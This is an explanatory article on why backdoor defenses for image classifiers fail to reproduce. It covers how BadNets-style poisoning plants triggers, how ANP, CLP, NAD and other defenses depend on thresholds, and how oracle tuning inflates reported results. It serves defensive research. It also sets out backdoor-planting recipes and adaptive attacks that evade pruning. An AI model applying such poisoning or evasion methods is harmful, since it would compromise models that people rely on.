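# Hyperparameter sensitivity and reproducibility failures in backdoor defense research

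## What a backdoor defense paper measures, and what can fail to reproduce

A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoor defense is a method for finding or removing such behavior. Most research on backdoors and defenses concerns models that classify images. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, analyzed 183 papers that propose backdoor defenses, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. When they tested some of these defenses on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, they found much weaker protection than the original papers had reported.

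### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to alter the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did this with MNIST, a standard collection of small gray images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images and brightened one pixel or a small group of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy. They gave the copies a false label, for example "5" for a picture of a 1, added them to the training set and trained the network. Because that corner is always dark in the original images, a bright corner always goes with the false label, and the network learns to associate the two.

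Gu and colleagues repeated the single-pixel attack for all 90 pairs of true and false digits. On images without the trigger, the network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, so a buyer who tested it on such images would not notice the backdoor. On images with the trigger, the network gave the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time.

"BadNets" is now the name for this kind of attack, which usually adds a small patch to the image, such as a white 3×3-pixel square. Other attacks blend a faint picture over the whole image, warp the image slightly, or leave the labels of the poisoned images correct.

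The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, needed only 250 poisoned images among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Definitions of the rate differ. Abad and colleagues divide the number of altered examples by the size of the training set, whereas Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, divide it by the number of clean examples. One poisoned image for every ten clean ones is therefore a rate of 9.1% under the first definition and 10% under the second.

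### Four families of defense

A defender who controls training can try to filter out the poisoned examples. Tran and colleagues first train a network on the possibly poisoned data. For each class, they take the network's internal representation of every image (the list of numbers that a late layer computes) and find the direction along which these representations vary most. Images far from the class average along that direction are suspect, because the network has learned to amplify the trigger's signal. Tran and colleagues remove the farthest images and train again from scratch. From each class they remove 1.5 times an assumed upper bound on the number of poisoned images, so a bound of 250 would mean removing 375 images from every class.

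Other methods inspect a trained model to determine whether it has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse (2019) computes, for each class, the smallest change that makes the model assign images from all other classes to it. An abnormally small change suggests a backdoor targeting that class. ABS (2019) stimulates neurons one at a time and looks for any that can alone push the output toward one label.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, observed that some neurons are inactive on clean images and respond only to the trigger. Their defender runs clean images through the model, removes neurons one by one starting with the least active, and stops when accuracy on clean images falls below a preset level. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (ANP), perturb the neurons in the way that does the most harm. ANP learns a value between 0 and 1 for each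 neuron based on how well the model withstands the perturbation, then removes every neuron whose value is below a threshold.

**Fine-tuning on clean data** continues training the model on a small set of trusted images. Liu and colleagues explained that this can fail because neurons that are inactive on clean images receive no correction from them, so the backdoor survives. Their proposal, fine-pruning, therefore prunes first and fine-tunes afterward. On a speech-recognition model whose trigger originally worked 77% of the time, plain fine-tuning reduced that rate to 44% and fine-pruning to 2%.

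Plain fine-tuning and fine-pruning are the field's two old, simple methods. Later papers regularly use them as baselines, which are existing methods that researchers compare a new one with.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers carry most of the claims about removing backdoors. Let *T* be a set of test images *x* with true labels *y*, let *f* be the model, let *t* be the attacker's target label, and let *x\** be the image *x* with the trigger added. Then:

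$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in T : f(x)=y\}|}{|T|}$$

$$\text{attack success rate (ASR)} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in T : y\neq t,\ f(x^{*})=t\}|}{|\{(x,y)\in T : y\neq t\}|}$$

The condition *y ≠ t* excludes images that already belong to the target class, as Dunnett and colleagues specify. With ten equally large classes, an evaluator who kept those images would measure an ASR of about 10% on a clean model.

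The table below shows results for one kind of victim model, the backdoored model to which a defense is applied. Wu and Wang planted a BadNets backdoor in a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, using CIFAR-10. Each defense had access to 500 clean images, and the percentages are averages over five runs. The last column converts the ASR into a number of images, out of the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images outside the target class.

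| Defense | Clean accuracy | ASR | Triggered images that get the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.73% | 99.97% | about 8,997 |
| Plain fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 90.48% | 11.70% | about 1,053 |
| Plain fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 87.23% | 2.95% | about 266 |
| Fine-pruning | 92.18% | 5.34% | about 481 |
| ANP | 90.20% | 0.45% | about 41 |

A good defense brings the ASR close to zero and barely lowers clean accuracy. Neither number means much alone, since a defender could remove any backdoor by making the model useless. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of the defenses at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences were reported with an ASR, but only about 48% and 39% with a clean accuracy. Part of this gap is legitimate, because a method that only inspects a model doesn't change its accuracy.

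A low ASR also does not show that the model works again. A repaired traffic-sign reader might no longer take a stop sign with a sticker for a speed limit, but take it for a warning sign instead. Some researchers therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, the paper behind a public toolkit for testing attacks and defenses, also use a combined score, the defense effectiveness rate:

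$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{drop in ASR}) - \max(0,\ \text{drop in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

By this formula, ANP scores 0.98 in the table above, and a defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. Combined scores can mislead, however. A defense that reduced this model to guessing, with 10% clean accuracy and an ASR of zero, would score 0.58 and rank above no defense.

### The choices behind a reported number

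The 0.45% in the last row of the table comes from one attack on one kind of network under one set of conditions. Any such figure depends on three groups of choices.

One group of settings is the victim's training recipe: the number of passes over the data (epochs), the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer, the data augmentation and the poisoning rate. A defense paper may describe its victim only as "a BadNets model", which could mean many different networks. Gu and colleagues themselves had to change the step size and batch size in some cases to get training to converge.

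Another group is the defense's own settings, or hyperparameters. In the table, doubling the learning rate of plain fine-tuning cuts the remaining ASR from 11.70% to 2.95% and lowers clean accuracy by a further three points. ANP has at least four hyperparameters: the size of the disturbance, the weight that balances accuracy against robustness, the learning rate and the pruning threshold. A real defender has to pick these values without seeing the ASR.

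The evaluator makes the remaining choices, which are the attacks, the datasets, the baselines and the random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run). Changing only the attack can make a defense that seemed effective look weak. In Wu and Wang's experiments, fine-pruning left an ASR of 5.34% against BadNets. Against Blended, which overlays a faint picture, it left 65.39% on the same type of network, while ANP left 0.46%.

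The evaluator also sets the clean-data budget, the amount of trusted data the defender is assumed to have. On CIFAR-10, Wu and Wang allowed 500 images in their main comparison. In the BackdoorBench evaluations, fine-tuning defenses had 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images. Dunnett and colleagues tried budgets from 20 to 1,000 images.

Dunnett and colleagues combined eight attacks, three datasets, four architectures and three poisoning rates, which makes 288 attack scenarios before any variation in the defense or its data. A typical defense paper covers a small part of such combinations.

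### Four events that go by the name of failure

Researchers who write that a defense "failed" in later tests may mean different things. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) uses "reproducibility" only when a different team obtains the results with the original code and data, and "replicability" when the code or data differ. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) further divides replicability into new implementations of the same experiment and new experiments that test the same hypothesis. For backdoor defenses, a workable division has four parts.

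**Published code may give a different result when rerun, or may not run at all.** According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), Olszewski and colleagues checked nearly 750 papers on AI in security published at four top conferences between 2013 and 2022. They could run 46% of the artifacts that came with the papers, and only 20% of the code repositories they tested gave the published results. These figures cover AI security research in general, and the rate for backdoor defenses may differ. In backdoor experiments, the random choice of images to poison is an additional source of instability. Wu and colleagues note that repeating an attack with a different selection often changes its success considerably.

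**A reimplementation gives a different number.** When another team reimplements a method from its description, they have to guess any details the paper omits, and they may guess wrong. Wu and colleagues excluded methods from BackdoorBench if they depend on third-party algorithms or rules of thumb, because too many settings or too much randomness made them hard to reproduce. The defenses in the toolkit are therefore, to some extent, selected for how well they can be reimplemented.

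**The method fails in a new setting that its threat model covers.** A threat model defines what the attacker can do and what the defender knows. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, call failures within these limits "non-robust cases". They occur because a defense is sensitive to the dataset, the task, the network architecture or its own hyperparameters, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything clever to cause them. To stay within the conditions that Neural Cleanse and ABS are meant to handle, Qiu and colleagues used a small fixed patch that covers 3.5% of the image, and they worked from the original source code.

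ABS detected a backdoor when half of the training images carried the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 11%, the attack success rate still exceeded 99%, but ABS missed the backdoor and gave the backdoored models scores close to those of clean ones. Even 11% is high for the field, where Abad and colleagues found that the most common rates are 1% and 5%.

Neural Cleanse cannot flag a two-class model, whether or not it has a backdoor. For each class, the method finds the size of the smallest input change that makes the model predict that class. It then computes an anomaly index, which is the distance of the smallest size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances, and flags the model if the index exceeds 2. With two classes, the median is halfway between the two sizes, so both distances are equal and the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67.

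Qiu and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse on four large networks and two datasets, and it separated the clean model from the backdoored one in only one of the eight combinations. This evidence is weaker than the arithmetic because each combination had only one clean and one backdoored model.

**An adaptive attack defeats the method.** An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack around it. Liu and colleagues attacked their own pruning step this way, by training a network whose backdoor shared neurons with its normal behavior. On a face-recognition model, pruning then cut clean accuracy to below 23% before it removed the backdoor. Abad and colleagues found some consideration of an adaptive attacker for about 58% of defenses.

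The boundary between non-robust cases and adaptive attacks is not always sharp. Qiu and colleagues count a training procedure that spreads the backdoor thinly over many neurons among the non-robust cases of ABS, even though it directly targets the assumption on which ABS relies. The distinction is still useful because an adaptive attack shows that a capable opponent can get around an idea, which is a familiar result in computer security and is little evidence of whether the original experiments were sound. The other three kinds of failure, the subject here, need no such opponent, and they mean that the published number reflected a particular experiment more than the defense.

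A single re-evaluation can involve several of these at once. Dunnett and colleagues ran some defenses through BackdoorBench's implementations with default settings. They ran others through the original authors' code, using the settings from the papers or, where the papers gave none, from the code. Abad and colleagues kept the official code's default settings even on datasets they had not been tuned for, and acknowledge that this probably made several defenses look worse than they could be. A poor result may therefore come from the method, the implementation or a setting that no longer fits, and finding out which requires experiments that vary one of these at a time.

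## How much results depend on the defense's own settings

A defender who downloads a published method cannot choose the attack or the way the attacker trained the model, but does have to choose the method's settings. A defense is sensitive to a hyperparameter if its results move a lot when that one setting changes and everything else stays the same. For a setting *h* that moves from *a* to *b*, two differences measure this:

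$$\Delta_{\text{ASR}} = \text{ASR}(h=b)-\text{ASR}(h=a), \qquad \Delta_{\text{acc}} = \text{clean accuracy}(h=b)-\text{clean accuracy}(h=a)$$

Doubling the learning rate in Wu and Wang's fine-tuning test changed the two results by −8.75 and −3.25 points. These figures describe only that step. They cannot show whether fine-tuning is more sensitive than a pruning method whose threshold moves from 0.1 to 0.2, because the two changes in settings have no common scale. It is more useful to compare how wide a range of settings each method works in. A defense that removes the backdoor at any threshold between 0.1 and 0.6 is much easier to use than one that needs a value between 0.20 and 0.25.

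### How ANP's threshold decides which neurons go

ANP is based on the observation that a slight shift in a model's weights and biases, chosen to increase errors on clean images as much as possible, causes more errors in a backdoored model than in a clean one. The backdoored model also tends to misclassify these images as the attacker's target class. Wu and Wang took this as a sign that the shift acts mainly on the neurons that carry the backdoor.

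ANP uses this to compute a mask, a list *m* with one number between 0 and 1 for each neuron:

$$\min_{m}\Big[\lambda\,L(m\odot w,\;b)+(1-\lambda)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here *w* and *b* are the model's weights and biases, *L* is the classification loss on the defender's clean images, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights by that neuron's number. The method goes through four steps:

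1. It sets every mask value to 1, which leaves the model as it was.
2. It searches for the disturbance, δ for the weights and ξ for the biases, that raises the loss most. Neither may exceed ε.
3. It adjusts the mask to lower the loss, both with and without the disturbance. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. Values fall for neurons that do a lot of harm when disturbed and stay high for neurons that normal classification needs.
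4. After many rounds of steps 2 and 3, it removes every neuron whose value is below a threshold and restores the others to full strength.

The last step removes every neuron whose mask value is below a threshold. In one layer, for example, three backdoor neurons might have mask values of 0.03, 0.08 and 0.24, and two useful neurons values of 0.19 and 0.35, with all the rest above 0.8. A threshold of 0.10 removes two of the backdoor neurons, but the third may be enough to keep the attack working. Raising the threshold to 0.20 removes a useful neuron, which lowers accuracy without weakening the backdoor. A threshold of 0.25 also removes the last backdoor neuron, and 0.40 removes the second useful one. Between 0.40 and 0.80, nothing changes. The ASR therefore tends to fall in jumps, and a small change in the threshold can have a very large effect or none.

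The other settings interact with the threshold. A larger ε or a smaller λ lowers the mask values, so the same threshold removes more neurons. The amount of clean data the defender has also matters. Dunnett and colleagues cite an analysis from the paper on a later method, adversarial weight masking (AWM), in which ANP stopped working on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 100 clean images.

The number of neurons a defense must remove also varies between backdoored models. Wu and colleagues applied ANP to two models with the same backdoor, planted by SIG, an attack that overlays a faint signal on the whole image. ANP removed 328 neurons from the model with a 5% poisoning rate and 466 from the model with a 10% rate. Triggered images still clustered together in the 5% model after pruning, which suggests that much of the backdoor had survived.

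A defender can instead set ANP to remove a fixed share of the neurons. The defender must then guess how many neurons the backdoor occupies rather than guess about mask values, and ANP will remove neurons even from a clean model.

Channel Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP) shows the same problem in a simpler form. CLP needs no data. It gives each filter (a neuron-like unit of an image network) a score for how strongly the filter can amplify a change in its input, and in each layer it removes the filters whose score exceeds

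$$\tau = \text{mean} + \lambda \times \text{standard deviation}$$

In a layer with 512 filters whose scores follow a bell curve, CLP would remove on average fewer than one filter at λ = 3, about 12 at λ = 2, and about 81 at λ = 1.

Dunnett and colleagues point out that in CLP's own supporting data, most filters react to the trigger to some degree, with no clear gap between backdoor filters and the rest. If there were such a gap, the choice of threshold would matter little, since any threshold within it would give the same result.

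### How learning rates and penalty weights act

Fine-tuning has no final cut, so its results usually change more gradually. Each training step moves the model's parameters θ by the learning rate η times the gradient of the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The gradient is large when the model makes mistakes and small when it does not. A backdoored model typically classifies clean images very accurately, so fine-tuning on them produces small gradients. Wu and colleagues measured this for a backdoor planted without changing any labels. At a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoored model classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning, which then barely changed its internal activity. At a 10% rate, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the activity much more.

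With a low learning rate, the parameters stay close to the attacker's values and the backdoor survives. A higher rate moves them farther, which disrupts the backdoor along with some of what the model had learned about ordinary images. How high the rate must be depends on how well the attacker's training fitted the clean data, which the defender doesn't control.

Many newer fine-tuning methods add a second term to the loss, with a weight λ that sets its strength. Neural attention distillation (NAD), for example, first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model, called the teacher. It then trains the original model, the student, both to classify clean images correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps, which record where in an image each layer responds most.

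$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda \times \text{mismatch with the teacher's attention maps}$$

If λ is close to zero, NAD is ordinary fine-tuning and has the same weakness. If λ is very large, training mostly matches the student to the teacher and neglects classification, so clean accuracy drops. A good value lies somewhere in between. NAD also depends on the teacher, which the first round of fine-tuning produces. Dunnett and colleagues note that if this round failed to weaken the backdoor, it is unclear what the student gains by imitating the teacher, whatever the value of λ.

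A loss weight that suits one network may also be wrong for another simply because the networks differ in size. AWM learns a mask like ANP's and adds λ times the sum of all mask values to the loss, to push the values down. The sum grows with the size of the network, but the classification loss does not, because it is an average. If every mask value is 0.5, the sum is 500 for a network with 1,000 filters and 2,000 for one with 4,000, so λ would have to be divided by four on the larger network to keep the same balance. Dunnett and colleagues find the same flaw in MM-BD, which limits how strongly neurons can respond, and a milder version in FST, which resets the last layer and pushes it away from its old values.

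### What happens when one setting varies

BackdoorBench has the broadest test of individual settings. Wu and colleagues varied one critical hyperparameter for each of several defenses and plotted the resulting clean accuracy and attack success rate. They ran these tests on PreAct-ResNet18 networks, a variant of ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with either a BadNets or a Blended backdoor at a 5% poisoning rate.

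The pruning methods were the most sensitive to their settings. In ANP, CLP and EP, the pruning setting very strongly affected both clean accuracy and ASR. NAD showed the trade-off described above. A large weight on matching the teacher severely reduced clean accuracy, and a small one left the ASR of the Blended attack high.

The results of two methods, anti-backdoor learning (ABL) and I-BAU, barely changed with their settings. During training, ABL isolates the images whose loss looks suspicious in the early epochs and then trains the model to forget them. I-BAU searches for a single image change that misleads the model on many inputs and trains the model to resist it. Wu and colleagues attribute the stability of both methods to the fact that each unlearns examples it has identified as poisoned or has reconstructed.

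The contrast between pruning and unlearning is plausible because it fits how the methods work. But the experiment covers one dataset, one architecture and one poisoning rate, so a flat curve there does not show that a method is robust. For example, ABL's setting hardly mattered against BadNets and Blended, but ABL still failed in one of Wu and colleagues' tests against the label-preserving backdoor mentioned above. At a 10% poisoning rate, all 500 images that ABL isolated were poisoned. At 5%, all 500 were clean, so the later unlearning step had no poisoned images to work with.

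The NAD result shows why the choice of attack matters. A sweep against BadNets alone might have suggested that a small weight was good enough, but the results against Blended showed that it was not. A single-attack sweep can support the conclusion that the reported result does not depend on one lucky value, but it cannot show that the chosen value suits another attack. Varying one setting at a time also misses interactions such as the one between ANP's ε and its threshold.

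Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the attacks and defenses they examined are sensitive to a few critical settings, even though the toolkit leaves out the methods that are hardest to reproduce.

### How many settings defenses have, and who tests them

Dunnett and colleagues surveyed 18 methods for removing backdoors. For each they recorded how many hyperparameters it adds and whether its developers had studied their effect. Twelve methods add at least one:

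| Hyperparameters counted | Developers tested them in at least one scenario | Developers reported no test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | AWM | NPD, SAU |
| 2 | BAERASER | none |
| 1 | ANP, BNP, CLP, FST, MM-BD, NAD | MESA, Neural Cleanse |

The other six methods, fine-pruning, RNP, FT-SAM, BCU, PBE and I-BAU, have a count of zero. So the developers of a third of the methods with such settings published no analysis of those settings. Dunnett and colleagues judge that most of the existing analyses are limited in extent.

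The survey's hyperparameter count covers only the quantities written as λ, which are mostly weights in a loss function, plus the multipliers that set the thresholds of CLP and BNP. A method with a count of zero can still require choices. Fine-pruning needs a level of clean accuracy at which to stop. RNP, like ANP, needs a threshold or a fixed share of neurons to prune. FT-SAM, PBE and I-BAU each need a limit on perturbation size, and BCU needs a set share of parameters to reset. The count includes only one of ANP's four or more settings.

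Having many settings does not predict bad results. SAU has three weights and no published test of them, yet it was one of the two most consistent methods in the survey's own benchmark. The important factor is how wide a range of values works for each setting, and when the survey appeared, nobody had published that for a third of the methods in the table.

Newer defenses continue to add thresholds. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense for models that learn tasks one after another. The defense sorts each class's training images into two clusters and treats the tighter one as suspicious. To avoid splitting a harmless class, it keeps the whole class if the smaller cluster holds more than 35% of the images and the class is at most 1.5 times as large as the median class.

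These constants create sharp thresholds. Suppose every class has 1,000 images, an attacker adds triggers to some images in one class without changing their labels, and the clustering separates the poisoned images perfectly. If 340 images are poisoned, the defense splits the class and can set them aside, but if 360 are poisoned, it keeps the whole class, including the poisoned images.

A later step gives each suspicious image a new label and returns it to the training set if a measure of disagreement, the gradient discrepancy, is below a threshold λ. Lin and colleagues offer a theorem that a suitable λ exists. Let ε now be the largest distance between the gradient of a correctly labeled image and a reference gradient *g*, and let γ be the smallest such distance for a poisoned image. If γ > 2ε, the theorem places the good values in this interval:

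$$\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2} < \lambda < \frac{\gamma^2}{2\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

With ‖*g*‖ = 1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.6, any λ between 0.08 and 0.18 works, so a defender might choose 0.15. Against a subtler attack with γ = 0.45, the upper limit falls to about 0.10, so a λ of 0.15 would let poisoned images back in. The defender cannot measure γ without knowing which images are poisoned, so a proof that a good λ exists is little help in finding one.

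The upper limit does not always hold either. The discrepancy depends only on the angle between two gradients, so if a poisoned image's gradient points the same way as the reference gradient but is twice as long, the discrepancy is zero even though the gradients are far apart.

### One set of defaults on three datasets

A defender who cannot tune a method will probably run it with its default settings. Abad and colleagues tested this case by using the default settings to run 16 defenses that had public, working code. They found that the default values mostly came from experiments in the original papers, which gave no clear strategy for choosing values in an unfamiliar situation.

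The tests covered three datasets of increasing difficulty: MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small color photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Abad and colleagues trained four architectures and used five attacks, generally at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. They also included unattacked models. Some defenses ran out of time or memory on the larger data. The 2,798 successful runs, not counting two of the detection methods, took more than 170 days of computing time.

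To summarize how steady each defense was across datasets, Abad and colleagues defined the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For a defense *d*, let *E* be the number of experiments, each with a fixed combination of conditions such as attack and architecture, and let *D* be the number of datasets:

$$\text{MADS}_d = \frac{1}{E\cdot D}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left|\text{ASR}_{d,e,i}-\mu_{d,e}\right|$$

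Here μ is the mean ASR of experiment *e* over the datasets. If a defense leaves ASRs of 10%, 40% and 70% on the three datasets, the mean is 40, the distances from it are 30, 0 and 30, and the score is 60/3 = 20. With three datasets, the score ranges from 0 to about 44. The maximum occurs when the ASR is 0% on two datasets and 100% on the third, or the reverse.

Most defenses' results varied considerably with their settings. Only Trap and Replace (TR), PDB and I-BAU showed close to zero variation, and Abad and colleagues warn against reading this as success. On ImageNet-1K, TR and I-BAU reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing, and PDB failed completely.

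MADS measures only the spread of the ASR, not its level, and has no term for clean accuracy. A defense that never works and leaves an ASR of 95% on all three datasets therefore gets a perfect score, as does one that destroys the clean accuracy of every model and leaves an ASR of zero everywhere.

The score can also be high for reasons unrelated to a defense's settings. Two of the five attacks, AdvDoor and Narcissus, were weak on MNIST even without a defense. An undefended model with attack success rates of 5%, 90% and 90% would score about 38.

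Both this experiment and BackdoorBench tested I-BAU. Its setting made little difference on CIFAR-10, but its default configuration made models unusable on ImageNet-1K. A method can evidently be insensitive to changes near its usual setting on a familiar dataset and still need a very different configuration on another, or not work there at all.

MADS cannot separate these two explanations, because changing the dataset also changes the number of classes, the image size and the attack strength. To show that the settings are responsible, an experimenter would have to retune each defense on each dataset and check whether the spread shrinks.

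The main objection to testing defenses at their default settings is that defaults may understate how well a defense can work. Abad and colleagues concede this but reply that defaults were the only fair and realistic option. They recommend that researchers who do tune give every defense in a comparison the same tuning effort.

The computing time needed for tuning supports the decision to keep the developers' settings. Trying just five values of one setting for each defense would have increased the total from 170 days to about 850. The argument that keeping those settings was fair is weaker, because the three datasets did not include CIFAR-10, the field's most common test set. Developers who had happened to tune on harder or more varied data therefore had an advantage.

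Testing defenses only at their default settings is partly realistic, because a defender cannot see the ASR. But anyone with a few trusted images can measure clean accuracy. On unattacked CIFAR-100 models, I-BAU at its default settings left an average clean accuracy of 39.6%, and AIBD, another defense for trained models, left 3.6%. Several other defenses left around 70%. An attentive defender who saw 3.6% accuracy would change the settings or drop the method, and a test restricted to defaults does not measure how well the method works after such a change. If the default settings preserve accuracy but leave the backdoor in place, the defender gets no such warning.

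## Settings chosen with knowledge of the attack

A researcher testing a defense knows more about the attack than a real defender would. The researcher planted the backdoor, knows the trigger and can measure the attack success rate after every change of settings. Oracle tuning means choosing the defense's settings using that measurement or any other information a real defender would not have. Real defenders cannot tune the defense this way, so the reported result does not show how well it would work for them. Abad and colleagues list bias in hyperparameter selection among the critical gaps in how the field evaluates defenses.

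### Why a defender cannot tune for a low attack success rate

Machine learning developers usually choose a setting by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on labeled data they have set aside. Dunnett and colleagues give two reasons why this does not work for removing backdoors. First, a defender has no images with the trigger, which are needed to measure the attack success rate, so they can tune to preserve clean accuracy but cannot tell whether the backdoor is gone. Second, images set aside for tuning are no longer available for the repair.

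Tuning for accuracy alone can also lead to the worse setting. In Wu and Wang's fine-tuning test, it would select the lower of the two learning rates, which left an attack success rate (ASR) about four times as high as the other rate did.

An invented example shows how much oracle tuning can distort a result. Suppose a defense has one threshold with three possible values, and a researcher tests it against two attacks:

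| Threshold | ASR left by attack A | ASR left by attack B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 90% | 47% |
| Middle | 30% | 35% | 32.5% |
| High | 85% | 6% | 45.5% |

A researcher who picks the best threshold for each attack reports attack success rates (ASRs) of 4% and 6%, an average of 5%. The best single threshold for both attacks averages 32.5%, and finding it also requires knowing the ASR. A defender who picked a threshold at random would get about 42% on average.

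The gap always runs in the same direction. For *n* attacks and any set of values *h*,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a}\min_{h}\text{ASR}_a(h)\;\le\;\min_{h}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a}\text{ASR}_a(h)$$

The two sides are equal only if one value is best for every attack. Trying more values can lower the left side but never raise it, so a researcher who tries more of them can report a better number even if the method is no better.

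The order in which the attacker and defender choose their settings also matters. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) suggests treating these choices as moves in a game. In the example, a defender who must commit to a threshold before the attacker chooses an attack should take the middle one, which leaves at most 35%. If the defender could see the attack first, the worst case would be 6%. Oracle tuning lets the defender move second, but in practice the attacker usually acts after the defense is public.

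### Five kinds of leaked knowledge

The ASR is the most valuable information an evaluator can leak to a defense. The table lists five other kinds, ordered from easiest to hardest for a real defender to do without.

| What the evaluator knows | How it helps the defense | What a real defender could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | Sets how many training examples to remove | Assume a high rate and lose more clean data |
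| Target label | Replaces the search for the attacked class | Run the method once for every class |
| Trigger size or position | Narrows the search for the trigger | Guess, and miss triggers that do not fit |
| Scores of the test cases | Places the threshold between clean and backdoored cases | Use scores from clean cases only |
| ASR on test data | Selects the setting with the best final result | Plant a substitute backdoor and hope that it behaves like the real one |

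The filter that Tran and colleagues proposed needs an assumed upper bound on the number of poisoned images in a class, and it removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a bound of 250, it removes 375 images per class, or 3,750 across CIFAR-10, and at least 3,500 of those are clean if the bound is correct. If the attacker poisoned 500 images in one class, at least 125 of them remain. A bound of 1,000 would catch more, but it would discard 15,000 images, about 30% of the training set. Tran and colleagues use the same symbol, ε, for this bound and for the actual number of poisoned images. A test that sets the two equal gives the filter the tightest correct bound, which a real defender would choose only by luck.

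Tran and colleagues also chose which network layer to report on by checking where the filter removed the most poisoned images. Only someone who knows which images are poisoned can run that check. The choice probably matters little, because the filter also worked on many of the other late layers.

Veldanda and Garg tested Neural Cleanse on nine backdoored models and had to supply the target label for six of them. Neural Cleanse repairs a model by first finding the attacked class and then training the model to ignore the trigger it has reconstructed for that class. Veldanda and Garg counted a defense as successful if it brought the attack success rate below 20%. Neural Cleanse succeeded on three models, and two of those successes depended on the supplied label. The third was against a sticky-note trigger with one target label, which is the case the method was designed for.

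Another defense in the same comparison, by Qiao and colleagues, needs the size and position of the trigger. Veldanda and Garg could not run it on five of the nine models, because those had several triggers, a trigger in two parts or a trigger that moved around. When it was given the missing information for a face-recognition model with sunglasses as the trigger, clean accuracy fell from 97.89% to 77.64%. Dunnett and colleagues left this method, which they call MESA, out of their benchmark because it needs knowledge of the trigger, and they excluded BAERASER for the same reason. Excluding a method avoids overstating its performance, but it also leaves unknown how well the method would work if a defender had to guess.

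### MNTD's threshold

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD, 2021) trains one network to detect backdoors in others. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, the defender first trains several thousand small "shadow" models, some clean and some with randomly generated backdoors, then feeds them all the same few inputs and collects their raw outputs. A separate network, the meta-classifier, learns from these outputs to score backdoored models higher than clean ones. Training also adjusts the inputs to make the outputs more informative. To inspect a new model, the defender runs the inputs through it, passes its outputs to the meta-classifier, and compares the resulting score with a threshold.

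The original paper mainly measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. AUC doesn't require a threshold, but a defender needs one to accept or reject a single model. Qiu and colleagues found that the released code used the median score of the test models as the threshold. Half of the 512 test models had backdoors, so the median separates the two groups almost perfectly if the detector ranks models well. A real defender has no such balanced collection, and if there is only one model to inspect, the median is that model's own score.

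Qiu and colleagues replaced this threshold with the median score of the training models, which a defender would have. Across five meta-classifiers, two datasets and two types of trigger, accuracy ranged from 49.80% to 52.54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

For the first MNIST meta-classifier, the median score used as the threshold was −4.69 on the training models and 15.70 on the test models with patch triggers. Nearly all test models, clean or not, apparently scored above −4.69, so the detector flagged them when it used the training threshold. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the scores shifted because the code trains the two sets of models with different settings.

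A shift like this does not change the AUC. If every clean model scored 10 and every backdoored one 20, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but a threshold of −4.69 would still flag every model. The published AUC may therefore be correct and still be of very little use to a defender judging one suspicious model.

### How BackdoorBench picks ANP's threshold

Wu and colleagues' toolkit, BackdoorBench, tunes one of its defenses, ANP, with the most valuable kind of knowledge about the attack, its success rate (ASR) on the test set. The code runs ANP at a range of pruning thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest ASR, as long as clean accuracy changes by less than 10% of its original value.

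Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured the effect of this rule in *TARE*. They had saved the results for every threshold, so they could apply another rule without further training. The alternative rule selects the highest threshold that stays within the same accuracy budget, and therefore prunes the most, without using the ASR. They compared the two rules on backdoored models and on control models that had the same training but practically no poisoned images. In the table, a removal is successful if it leaves an ASR of at most 5%. WaNet is an attack that warps the image slightly.

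| Attack | Accuracy lost by the control models, threshold chosen by ASR | Accuracy lost by the control models, threshold chosen without ASR | Successful removals from backdoored models, under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.49 points | 6.44 points | 11 of 11 |
| WaNet | 1.78 points | 6.79 points | 8 of 8 |
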